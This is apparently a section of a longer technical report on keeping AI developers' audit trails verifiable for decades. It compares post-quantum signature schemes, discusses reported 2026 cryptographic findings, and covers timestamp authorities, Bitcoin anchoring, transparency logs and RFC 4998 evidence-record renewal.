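| SLH-DSA-256s (small, highest level) | Break the hash function | 64 | 29,792 |
| LMS, 20 levels | Break the hash function, or exploit a reused key | 56 | 1,772 |
| XMSS, 20 levels | Break the hash function, or exploit a reused key | 68 | 2,820 |

Public key size hardly matters for an archive, since one key can sign thousands of records. Among the hash-based schemes, SLH-DSA seems the better choice unless the signer already runs suitable hardware. LMS and XMSS have smaller signatures, but few archives need to save a few kilobytes per record, and many would struggle to guarantee, as those two schemes require, that nobody ever restores the wrong backup.

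### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal research version of its model Claude. Three of them support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of structure used in both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

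Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of a newly formed panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters mainly because of how it scales to larger lattices. For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the attack takes about *n*^(O(log *n*)) steps, which grows far more slowly than the exponential number of steps cryptographers had expected.

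At the sizes people use, the attack is much less effective than the older ones, which are themselves far from practical. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, under assumptions that favour the attacker. ML-DSA also reaches higher security levels by adding blocks of 256 numbers rather than enlarging each block, so its stronger versions don't grow in the way that helps the attack most.

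Sources disagree about what comes next. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but says it is still an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, advises current users to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys is more likely to cause harm than the attack is.

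That advice is right for a website, which can switch to another scheme if the attack improves. But an archive has to worry about the "long run", and a signature that is safe in 2026 but forgeable in 2045 would be a serious problem for it. The papers are a good reason not to depend on ML-DSA alone for long-lived records, though they don't rule it out. Anthropic found no improved attack on generic lattices. CIRG counts this as evidence in their favour, but none of NIST's signature standards uses them.

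### The weaknesses that nobody has named

A second set of findings, about which the public knows much less, concerns cryptography already in wide use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US bodies played down any immediate threat in a joint statement, but also said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The statement appeared on 2 December, the same day the NSA called for faster migration.

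Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name the algorithms. It says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

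If the weaknesses have always existed, as the statement says, a signature from 2016 is as exposed as one from 2026, even though it predates the discovery. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, but a verifier in 2051 will want to know when forgery first became possible, and for whom. An archive should save the public statements from these weeks now, since they may be the best evidence on that question for a long time.

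Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256. Websites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Hurst counted about 23% of the web's unexpired certificates as affected, most of them issued by Google's own certificate authority.

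Chrome's rule doesn't check the website's own key, and it doesn't apply to private authorities that an organisation has set up. An AI developer that signs its audit trail through a private P-256 authority would get no warning from Chrome, so someone has to search the archive's certificate chains. That search would also find keys that the archive can't change, such as the 256-bit key at the top of Intel's attestation chain.

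### Two readings of the NSA's advice

Specialists have tried to infer which algorithms are weak from what the NSA asks people to look for, because its advisory doesn't name the weak ones. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda points to a list of algorithms that operators should find in their systems, which includes Ed25519's family and every elliptic curve for ECDSA except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. The advisory also accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the keys at the top of a certificate chain during the transition.

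Hurst read the same list that day and drew a less confident conclusion. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected to see them again even if nobody had found a new attack. On this reading, the urgency may only reflect how long governments take to replace equipment. Two days later, after Chrome's announcement, Hurst wrote that the new rule supported Valsorda's view, but that nobody had yet said what the advance was.

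Other evidence is mixed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, and said the company had been briefed. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian also notes that NIST, in a short statement on 3 December, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards but did not seem to address the private disclosures.

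An archivist doesn't have to settle this, because Valsorda and Hurst agree that organisations should move to post-quantum schemes quickly. An archive gains nothing by signing a new record with a 256-bit curve alone. Old records are harder to protect. Valsorda points out that signatures are safe only once a system has stopped trusting every vulnerable key. A browser can delete its old keys, but a verifier in 2051 will need them to check records from 2026. The archive therefore has to keep the old keys, along with separate evidence of when each record existed.

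### What Kao proved and measured

Kao's paper on post-quantum audit evidence is unusual in dealing directly with AI records. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which sells a system of this kind. The code is unreleased and the system is part of ongoing patent applications, so outsiders can check the proofs but not the software.

The paper defines security through three games. In each, an attacker with a quantum computer can ask the system for genuine records of any events it chooses, then tries to produce something false that passes the checks.

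- In "Q-Audit Integrity", the attacker wins by producing a valid record that the system never issued, such as a declaration of 10 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion.
- In "Q-Non-Equivocation", the attacker wins by producing two different logs that both pass and that have the same final hash.
- In "Q-Binding", the attacker wins by producing one record that is valid for two different events.

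Kao proves that a simple design, which hashes each record, signs the hash and links the records in a chain, resists all three attacks. For the first game the result is

chance of a false record ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding a hash collision,

where a collision means two different inputs with the same hash. For the other two games only the second term appears. So if the signature scheme fails in 2040 but the hash function holds, an attacker could issue new false records but still couldn't alter a log whose final hash somebody had kept safely since 2026.

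The first proof has a small gap. It counts a second valid signature on a genuine record as a forgery, but the standard assumption it starts from doesn't rule out such signatures. ML-DSA is designed to prevent them, and a second signature on a genuine record would do little harm anyway. The second definition has a larger limitation. It covers only logs with the same final hash, so a scheme can satisfy it and still let an operator show two auditors different logs with different final hashes. The auditors have to compare the hashes to catch this.

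With Ed25519 signatures, Kao measured the existing system at about 35,000 records per second on one processor core and 280,000 on 16 cores. Kao calls this nearly linear scaling, but linear scaling would give about 560,000. The speeds for the post-quantum schemes are single-core estimates that Kao took from other researchers' benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from those estimates.

| Scheme | Signatures per second | Checks per second | Size of one record | Time to sign 10 million records |
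|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 35,000 | 12,000 | 320 bytes | 5 minutes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3.6 kilobytes | 33 minutes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 4.9 kilobytes | 56 minutes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 5 | 200 | 8.1 kilobytes | 23 days |

The paper describes its 320- to 512-byte records as compact, but their layout leaves at most 256 bytes for the signature, and ML-DSA-65 needs 13 times as much. Records in a post-quantum version would still have a fixed size, which makes storage easy to plan, but they would no longer be compact.

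### One scheme or two

Kao's first suggestion is a hybrid, which signs each new record twice, once with the system's current scheme and once with a post-quantum one. The verifier accepts a record only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. CIRG also encourages hybrids and specifies that the two schemes should have different mathematical foundations.

The usual pairing is an elliptic curve with ML-DSA. This makes sense for a website that wants protection against an unexpected flaw in a young scheme over the next few years. It makes less sense for an archive, because everyone expects the elliptic curve to fail once large quantum computers exist, and if Valsorda is right, a 256-bit curve may already be weak. By 2051 the record could easily be relying on ML-DSA alone, which the second signature was meant to prevent.

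ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would be a better pair for long-lived records. Neither has a known weakness that a quantum computer could exploit in practice, and progress in attacking the lattice problems behind ML-DSA wouldn't help break the hash functions behind SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA also adds almost no new risk, because an archive already depends on its hash function for every commitment and Merkle tree. If that function failed badly enough to break SLH-DSA, the archive would also lose most of its other evidence.

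SLH-DSA is fast enough for most archives, although speed is the main argument against it. An archive that adds ten million records in a decade adds about 2,700 a day. At five signatures per second, one processor core would sign a day's records in about nine minutes. If each record carried both an ML-DSA-87 and an SLH-DSA-128s signature, it would take up about 12.7 kilobytes, and all ten million would take up about 127 gigabytes. At the archive prices given earlier, storing one copy for 25 years would cost around $40.

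For a busy chatbot producing 242 records per second, the rate of the safety-filter log that confirms every entry on disk, SLH-DSA would fully occupy about 49 cores. The operator could instead sign individual entries with ML-DSA and use SLH-DSA to sign a single Merkle root covering many of them. It could also sign a few important documents, such as the declaration and the release approval, directly with both schemes.

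Valsorda notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems allow only ML-DSA as a general-purpose signature scheme and require its largest version, ML-DSA-87. A laboratory under those rules couldn't replace ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, and would have to ask whether it may use both. CIRG likewise recommends the highest security level that an application can support. An archive can easily follow this advice, since an ML-DSA-87 signature is only 1,318 bytes larger than an ML-DSA-65 signature.

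A hybrid signature is only as strong as its weaker scheme if software in 2051 accepts a record when either signature is valid. The signed text should therefore state that the record has two signatures and that both must pass. Otherwise, a verifier who finds only one couldn't tell whether the other had been lost or had never existed. The two secret keys should also be stored in different places, because a thief who steals both from the same machine can forge records without breaking either scheme.

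The archive may eventually have to replace any signature scheme it chooses. Kao recommends a record format that isn't tied to one scheme, so that an operator can add another without redesigning the log. Each record should name its exact scheme and version, and the archive should keep the text of the standard with some worked examples. With those and a working hash function, a competent programmer could write a new checker for SLH-DSA in 2051. Writing one for ML-DSA would take more mathematics but should also be possible.

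### Official deadlines

The current deadlines apply mostly to governments and websites, and several have moved forward during 2026.

| Date | Who or what it applies to | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems | They must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 15 March 2027 | Public certificate authorities | Chrome stops trusting their P-256 keys |
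| Mid-2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | The companies plan to finish their move |
| 2029 | Google's own systems | Google plans to finish its move |
| 2030 | US federal agencies | They must complete the transition |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves under NIST standards | NIST discourages them at every key size |
| 1 January 2031 | High-priority systems in the UK | Owners should have finished the most important work |
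| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves under NIST standards | NIST no longer allows them |

The two dates come from NIST's final report on the transition, published in October 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, so switching to a longer RSA key doesn't avoid the deadline. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) adds that federal agencies have a separate 2031 milestone for digital signatures, a year later than the one for agreeing on encryption keys. That order makes sense for ordinary systems, where recorded traffic is the more urgent problem.

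These dates may change. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that some former government experts see the recent moves as preparation for future uncertainty, not a response to a major break in encryption. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its existing timetable and still recommends a measured approach for most users.

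No deadline in the table requires a private AI developer to protect its audit trail. If the hypothetical developer waited until 2030, it would add four more years of records with only an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, and someone would have to protect all of them later. Adding a post-quantum signature to new records now takes very little work by comparison, and the developer can do it without knowing which algorithms the AI companies have found to be weak.

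## Proving when a record existed

Even the strongest signature scheme can't stop a signer from lying about the date. In the invented case, anyone who holds the 2026 key in 2049, or has broken its algorithm by then, can sign a declaration and date it December 2026.

In an example that Bitcoin developer Peter Todd published in 2016, the signature on one of his software releases is dated 02:40:18, and an independent timestamp is dated 02:45:43. The first time comes from the signer's computer, which could have been set to any time, so only the independent timestamp is evidence of when the signature existed.

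Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explained how a timestamp can keep a signature useful as evidence after its signature scheme is broken. Suppose somebody timestamps a declaration together with its signature in 2026, and the scheme is broken in 2035. The timestamp shows that the signature existed when only the holder of the secret key could have made it, so it is still good evidence in 2051. Without the timestamp, it could be a forgery from any year after 2035. The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the declaration, because otherwise a forger could take a text that existed in 2026 and forge a signature on it after 2035.

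As with flaws in chips, the timestamp proves much less if somebody could already forge signatures in secret by 2026.

A timestamp shows only the latest date on which a record could have been created. To show the earliest date, the record must contain something that nobody could have predicted before then, such as that day's closing share prices or the nonce in a chip's statement.

### Timestamp authorities

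The standard method is to ask an outside organisation, called a time-stamping authority, to sign the date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the procedure. The developer sends the authority a hash of the signature, so the authority never sees the record. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, then signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else. The signed result is called a token.

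In 2051 the verifier checks the token and reads its date. The date must fall within the validity period of the developer's certificate and before any revocation of that certificate. The verifier is trusting the authority to be honest, keep an accurate clock and protect its key. The protocol doesn't prevent an authority from signing a false date to help a customer.

If the authority closes in an orderly way, it revokes its certificate and states a reason, such as the end of its operations. Tokens from before the revocation then remain valid. If it revokes the certificate without stating a reason, the standard treats every token signed with that key as invalid. A stolen key also invalidates every token, since the thief could issue tokens with any past date. A complete list of the authority's genuine tokens might separate them from the forgeries, but the authority may not have kept one. Adams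 and colleagues also suggest getting tokens from two authorities. This seems well worth doing for a record that has to last 25 years, because a forger would then need both keys.

A token normally leaves out the authority's certificate unless the requester asks for it. An archivist could easily overlook this setting in 2026 and have no way to get the certificate in 2051. Each token also has a code for the policy under which the authority issued it, so the archive should save the policy itself.

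### Linked records and a number in the newspaper

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a service that couldn't issue a false date even if its operator tried to. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later.

Their service links each certificate to the one before. If the developer's request is number 5,000, its certificate contains the record's hash and details from certificate 4,999, and certificate 5,001 will contain details from certificate 5,000. To insert a backdated record, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold. A suspicious verifier can ask the owner of certificate 5,001 to produce it, then the owner of 5,002, and so on. The service could still cheat by inventing a chain of customers, but the chain would have to be longer than any verifier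 was willing to follow.

The links depend on hashes, so a quantum computer that could forge signatures wouldn't undo them. But the method relies on customers keeping their certificates, and a verifier in 2051 would have to find strangers who used the service in 2026. Haber and Stornetta offered a version that links each certificate to several neighbours, so not every customer has to keep theirs.

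They also proposed a scheme with no central service. The record's hash would select a group of users, in effect at random, and each would sign the date. If the hash selected 100 users and half of all users were willing to lie, a forger would need about 2^100 attempts to find a record whose hash selected only liars. For an archive, the drawback is that those 100 signatures will become less secure over time, like any other digital signatures.

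The 1992 paper replaced the chain with a Merkle tree and suggested printing the root in a newspaper. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so nobody could realistically alter every copy. The company Surety used this method in *The New York Times*. One of the inventors explains in *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, an article from the accountants' society NYSSCPA, that the printed number depends on every request Surety has received since 1995.

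According to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, a customer can check a record with only its "seal" and the number printed in the newspaper, without the company's help. The verifier then has to trust the hash function and the libraries that keep the newspaper. The customer still has to keep the seal, because nobody can recreate it from the newspaper. If the number appears once a week, it can date a record only to within about a week, which is precise enough for most disputes about a model's release.

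### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin's ledger can serve the same purpose as the newspaper. The ledger is a blockchain, a sequence of blocks in which each block contains a hash of the previous one. Thousands of computers hold copies, and adding a block takes an enormous amount of computation. Changing an old block would require redoing that computation for it and every later block.

Todd created OpenTimestamps, a free service that puts Merkle roots into Bitcoin transactions. Its servers combine the hashes that arrive each second into a tree, then combine the roots of those trees into larger trees until one transaction covers them all. Each Bitcoin block also has a Merkle tree of its transactions, whose root is stored in the block's 80-byte header. The proof lists the steps that lead from the record's hash to the header. A verifier repeats these steps and reads the time from the header. Todd considers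 that time very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certain to be accurate to within a day.

Users get a proof in about a second, but it is incomplete at first. It points to a "calendar" server, whose operator promises to supply the remaining steps once Bitcoin has confirmed the transaction, usually a few hours later. The software uses two calendars by default, and either one is enough. If both closed before the user fetched the remaining steps, the root would still be in Bitcoin but nobody could connect the record to it. An archive should fetch the complete proof within days and store it with the record.

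After that, the verifier needs only the record, the proof and a trustworthy copy of the block headers. Bitcoin had fewer than a million blocks in late 2026, so all the headers take up less than 80 megabytes. The dates depend on hashes, not on the elliptic-curve signatures that people use to spend bitcoins. If people abandoned Bitcoin, someone with the faster computers of 2051 might be able to redo the work of 2026 and produce a false history. Libraries that had saved the headers in 2026 could expose it, so an archive shouldn't rely on Bitcoin users alone to keep copies.

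The method can handle very large collections. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used it to timestamp 750 million of the Internet Archive's files.

### Transparency logs

Outsiders can inspect a transparency log while it is running, so they can catch its operator cheating. In Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, certificate authorities submit the website certificates they issue to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates that somebody else obtained in their name. Major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, which gives the authorities a strong reason to take part.

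Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extended this idea to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published the design, known as SCITT, in June 2026. A developer signs a statement, or just a hash of it if the contents are secret, and submits it to a log. The operator checks the signature, applies its published rules and adds the statement to the log. It then returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.

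A verifier can check the receipt without contacting the operator. The operator must record its rules and trust anchors in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the original checks. This should help a verifier in 2051, who would otherwise have to guess why the operator accepted a particular key in 2026.

A receipt is weaker evidence of the date than of inclusion, because the date comes from the operator's own clock. The date can matter even over short periods. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, issues signing certificates that last about ten minutes, so almost every check of a signature takes place after the certificate has expired. The policy for its timestamp authority, *tsa-policy.md*, explains that a timestamp can prove that a signature was made while the certificate was valid.

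If the operator disappears, saved receipts will still pass the check, but nobody can examine the rest of the log unless someone kept a copy. Certificate Transparency is a poor model here because its operators divide their logs by the year in which certificates expire and usually shut each log down some time afterwards. An AI archive would need a commitment to keep old logs available, or several outside copies.

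If a log's key is stolen, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. This would remove legitimate statements added after the theft, and their owners would have to resubmit them under a later date.

| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | What the verifier needs if the operator has gone | Precision of the date |
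|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority, its clock and its key | Token, certificate chain and revocation lists | Often a second or better |
| Newspaper | The hash function and the libraries | Seal and a copy of the newspaper | The time between printings |
| Bitcoin | The hash functions and the copies of the ledger | Complete proof and block headers | A few hours |
| Transparency log | The operator, unless others watched the log | Receipt, the log's public key and preferably a copy of the log | Depends on the operator's clock |

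A developer can combine these methods, using a token for a precise date and a Bitcoin proof or a newspaper to protect against a dishonest authority. Todd designed the OpenTimestamps format so that one proof could eventually hold several kinds of timestamp, including ordinary tokens.

### One signature for a million records

All these methods work better if the archive timestamps a Merkle root rather than every record. An audit trail with a million entries fits in a tree with 20 levels, which has room for 2^20, or 1,048,576. Each entry then needs an inclusion proof of 20 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes. The table compares this with an ML-DSA-65 signature on every entry, using Kao's speed for one processor core.

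| | Sign every entry | Sign one root |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Time spent signing | 200 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| Space for signatures | 3.3 gigabytes | 3.3 kilobytes |
| Space for inclusion proofs | None | 640 megabytes |
| Evidence needed to check one entry by itself | 3,309 bytes | 3,949 bytes |

Building the tree takes little extra time. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* built and signed a tree of 100,000 entries in 97 milliseconds, so a million should take about a second on similar hardware.

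Using a single root takes about a fifth of the space overall, although someone who receives only one entry needs slightly more data than before. Storing the tree once, in about 64 megabytes, and producing proofs on request would save more space, but keeping a proof with each entry is safer because losing the tree could make the surviving entries impossible to check.

The main advantage is that an outsider has to date only one number, the root. The archive needs one token instead of a million, a newspaper can print the root in a single line, and whoever renews the evidence later will have far fewer timestamps to replace. The saving in space hardly matters, since storing 3.3 gigabytes for 25 years costs about a dollar at the archive prices given earlier.

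The disadvantage is that an operator can change entries until it publishes the root. Monthly roots would leave some entries exposed for almost a month. Hourly roots would shorten that period, and a year of them would need only 8,760 signatures, or about 29 megabytes.

### A log with two histories

Consistency proofs expose an operator who rewrites a log after publishing its root. Suppose an auditor of the eight-record tree in the invented case saved its root, h1234, when it had only four records. Once the log has grown to eight records, the operator sends the auditor h5678. The auditor hashes h1234 together with h5678 and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator has altered one of the first four records, the new tree has a different left half, and the operator can't find an h5678 that makes the check succeed. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs about 20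 hashes.

An operator that keeps two versions of the log can still pass this check. After the fourth record, it could show a regulator a version in which the model answered three dangerous requests, and show a foreign inspector one in which it answered 30. Both versions are consistent with h1234. The regulator and the inspector will find the fraud only if they compare roots, which would give them two different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the operator. Anyone can check that evidence, and the operator can't easily explain it away.

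In 2051 it may be too late to compare the two versions, because only one may have survived. Witnesses therefore compare roots while the log is running. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't need to store the log or check whether the entries are true. The archive keeps the witnesses' signatures with the root, and the verifier needs their public keys as well as the operator's.

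The more signatures a verifier requires, the more witnesses must be dishonest for a fraud to succeed. Suppose there are five witnesses and the verifier requires signatures from any three. One dishonest witness is then enough, because it can sign two conflicting versions of the log while two honest witnesses see and sign one version and the other two see and sign the second. If the verifier requires four signatures, at least three witnesses have to be dishonest, but the log has to wait whenever two witnesses are offline. For an audit trail, the extra protection seems worth a delay of a few hours.

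Like stored copies, witnesses also have to be independent. Five that answer to the same government would reassure a rival state very little.

### The other version in the drawer

A perfect timestamp can't prove that the developer stamped only one version. In December 2026 the developer could sign and timestamp two declarations, one putting the training run at 1.8 × 10^25 operations and the other at 1.2 × 10^26, and publish neither. In 2051 it could produce whichever one suited it, with a genuine date. Since a timestamp costs almost nothing, the developer could stamp a hundred versions this way.

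Todd gives the example of a colleague who disputes what someone wrote in a chat the year before. A timestamped copy of the chat is convincing only if its owner had no reason at the time to timestamp a false copy too. An ordinary log entry that became important 20 years later therefore deserves more trust than a declaration that was obviously important from the start. For the same reason, a timestamp from 2026 is strong evidence that nobody invented a record to win a dispute that began in 2049.

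A public log can reveal rival versions of a record. In SCITT, each statement identifies its issuer and subject, so a reader can look for everything the developer has registered about a model. The developer could still hide a second version under another subject name or in a different log, since Birkholz and colleagues expect there to be many independent logs. They also acknowledge that issuers can choose which statements to register. The search is convincing only if the developer committed in advance to one log and one name for the model, and if verifiers refuse any declaration not registered there under that name.

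### Use on AI systems

Transparency logs already cover some AI software. Since 2024 Apple has logged the software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI models for its phones and computers. The devices will not send a request to a server whose software is not in the log. The log does not record what the models did.

In 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. It can use Sigstore, which records signatures in a public log. NVIDIA has begun signing models in its own catalogue in the same format. The format also allows signing with ordinary keys, so a signed model doesn't necessarily have a log entry or an independent date.

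There is much less evidence that these methods are used for evaluations and agent logs. The enclave audits of Schnabl and colleagues and the decision log in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* are both prototypes. No large AI developer appears to routinely publish timestamps or log entries for its evaluation results. Newspaper printing and Bitcoin anchoring have long been used, but for other kinds of documents.

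Interest in applying SCITT to AI is growing quickly, at least in draft proposals. In late November 2026 the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed about twenty, mostly covering the actions of AI agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the working group had not adopted any of them. Software companies have made more progress with the underlying technology. Microsoft, for example, documents a signing-transparency service with receipts that customers can check against a Merkle root.

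One of the drafts, from September, concerns evaluation criteria that testers fix before a run. If testers also had to register every run in advance, a log could show which runs went unreported, as trial registers do in medicine.

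## Renewing the proofs before their algorithms fail

A timestamp token is itself a signature, so it too can become forgeable. If the authority that stamped the 2026 declaration signs with RSA, anyone who can forge RSA signatures in 2040 can make a token dated December 2026. To guard against this, the archive has to get a new timestamp over the old token, from an authority with a stronger scheme, while nobody can yet forge the old one. If the new timestamp dates from 2033, a verifier in 2051 can conclude that the old token existed in 2033, when nobody could have forged it, so its own date of 2026 is believable.

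The central rule of long-term archiving is therefore to cover old evidence with new evidence while the old is still sound. A timestamp added after the old evidence's algorithm is broken shows only that the old token existed by then, and that token could be a forgery.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned the rule into an internet standard, RFC 4998. It was written with signed documents in mind that people must keep for 30 years or more. An "evidence record" is a growing chain of timestamps that an archive can store inside the file or beside it. Bouncy Castle, which is free software, has functions for both of the standard's renewals, documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. AI developers don't appear to use evidence records for their audit trails, although the format works for any kind of file.

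### A weakening signature and a weakening hash

An archive uses timestamp renewal when a signature algorithm is weakening or an authority's certificate is about to expire. It hashes the old token and gets a new timestamp on that hash, without having to open the records. It can also put thousands of old tokens into one Merkle tree and renew them all with a single timestamp. An archive that collected one token a day for ten years would have about 3,650 tokens, and each would need an inclusion proof of only 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

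This is not enough when the hash function is the weak part. The old token contains only a hash, so if somebody could make a different declaration with the same hash, the false declaration would fit the old token and every later token on top of it. The archive then needs a hash-tree renewal, which means reading all the original data again. It chooses a new hash function, H, and makes three calculations for each record:

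- a = H(the record)
- b = H(all the earlier timestamps and proofs for that record)
- c = H(a followed by b)

The values of c become the bottom row of a new Merkle tree, and an authority timestamps its root. Including the value a links the record to the new hash function, and including b prevents anyone from replacing the old evidence later. If the archive has deleted some records, the rest keep their proofs.

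The standard is inconsistent about the last calculation. Its instructions put a before b, but its worked example sorts the two values first, which reverses them about half the time. An archive should note which order its software used, so that a verifier doesn't mistake a difference in programming for tampering.

The archive should also check each record against its old hash before computing the new one. The steps in RFC 4998 don't include this check, but without it the archive could give a damaged record a new hash and not discover the damage until somebody checked the whole chain. The archive already has the record open, so the check adds only some computing.

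### The 2026 declaration, renewed twice

The dates in this example are illustrative, not predictions of when any algorithm will fail. In December 2026, an archive puts the developer's eight records into a Merkle tree using SHA-256, and an authority timestamps the root with an RSA signature.

In 2033 RSA is still unbroken, but official bodies have begun to phase it out. The archive checks the 2026 token, hashes it and gets a new timestamp from an authority that signs with ML-DSA-87, without opening the eight records. The archive must keep using SHA-256 at this stage, because the standard requires all the trees in one chain to use the same hash function.

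In 2041 researchers publish a theoretical attack on SHA-256, and in 2043 the archive carries out a hash-tree renewal with SHA3-512, which has a different internal design. The new authority signs with SLH-DSA, which has one version built on SHA-256's family and another built on SHA-3's. The archive has to make sure the authority uses the SHA-3 version.

| After | What the verifier would hold | What must still be secure on the day of the check |
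|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The declaration, its inclusion proof and the 2026 token | SHA-256 and RSA |
| 2033 | The same, plus the 2033 token | SHA-256 and ML-DSA |
| 2043 | The same, plus a second inclusion proof and the 2043 token | SHA-3's family |

The verifier in 2051 starts with the newest token, which shows that the declaration and both older tokens existed in 2043. ML-DSA and SHA-256 were still sound then, so the 2033 token is genuine, and it shows that the 2026 token existed in 2033. RSA was still sound in 2033, so the 2026 token is genuine too, and the declaration existed in December 2026, even if someone can forge RSA signatures in 2051.

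At each step the verifier needs the authority's certificates and some record of when experts still trusted each algorithm. An evidence record has a place for this information, but the timestamps don't protect it. The archive could protect it by filing it as an ordinary record in the next tree.

The second renewal takes much more work than the first. At one gigabyte per second, reading the two checkpoints among the eight records would take about 100 minutes. If the developer had kept a thousand checkpoints, at three terabytes each, reading them all would take about five weeks.

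### Guidelines and services

Germany has written these renewals into its rules for public records. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline, TR-ESOR, mainly for public authorities but also recommends it to companies. The part on renewal, BSI's *ArchiSig-Modul* (2018), is based on RFC 4998. It quotes a German law requiring that data carrying "qualified" signatures or timestamps (the highest legal grade in the European Union) be protected again, where necessary, before time weakens the existing protection.

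According to BSI, software can't detect that an algorithm is about to fail, so an administrator usually has to start the renewal. The software must first check the old token's signature and certificates, and must refuse to renew a token that fails. Otherwise a forgery might go unnoticed until somebody asked for the evidence, perhaps years later. The guideline doesn't require the archive to check every stored file during renewal, because that would be far too much work. A timestamp renewal can therefore succeed even if a disk has damaged the record it covers, so the archive still needs to compare its copies regularly.

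For very large archives, BSI warns that renewing a hash tree can take months, during which the old protection may no longer be adequate. It recommends keeping at least two parallel trees from the start, with hash functions from different families, so that one still protects the archive if the other weakens. An AI developer could do this with little overhead by computing both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-512 hash when it first files a checkpoint. The second hash adds 64 bytes to the record and could save the developer from rereading three petabytes urgently.

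Public archives have published little about how renewal works in practice. BSI changed TR-ESOR's formats after users and manufacturers reported their experience with large files and large volumes of data, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to archive model weights. But BSI gives no figures for a completed hash-tree renewal. Such a renewal is the most demanding part of the method, and it has the least public evidence because an archive that has used SHA-256 since it opened has not yet needed one.

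ETSI (2025), the European standards body for telecommunications and electronic signatures, sets requirements for companies that sell preservation as a service. Its standard allows evidence records as a technique and covers unsigned data as well as signed documents, so an evaluation log would qualify. It does not cover converting obsolete file formats. Since December 2025, the European Union has also had detailed rules for qualified archiving services, which may hire a qualified preservation service to look after the signatures.

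A service under ETSI's standard can store the records, hold them temporarily, or receive only their hashes. The last option will appeal to an AI developer with secrets. However, a service with only a SHA-256 hash can renew timestamps by itself, but it can't carry out a hash-tree renewal, because only someone with the record can compute the new hash. If the developer closes before SHA-256 weakens and nobody else has the record, no one can renew the link between the record and its proof.

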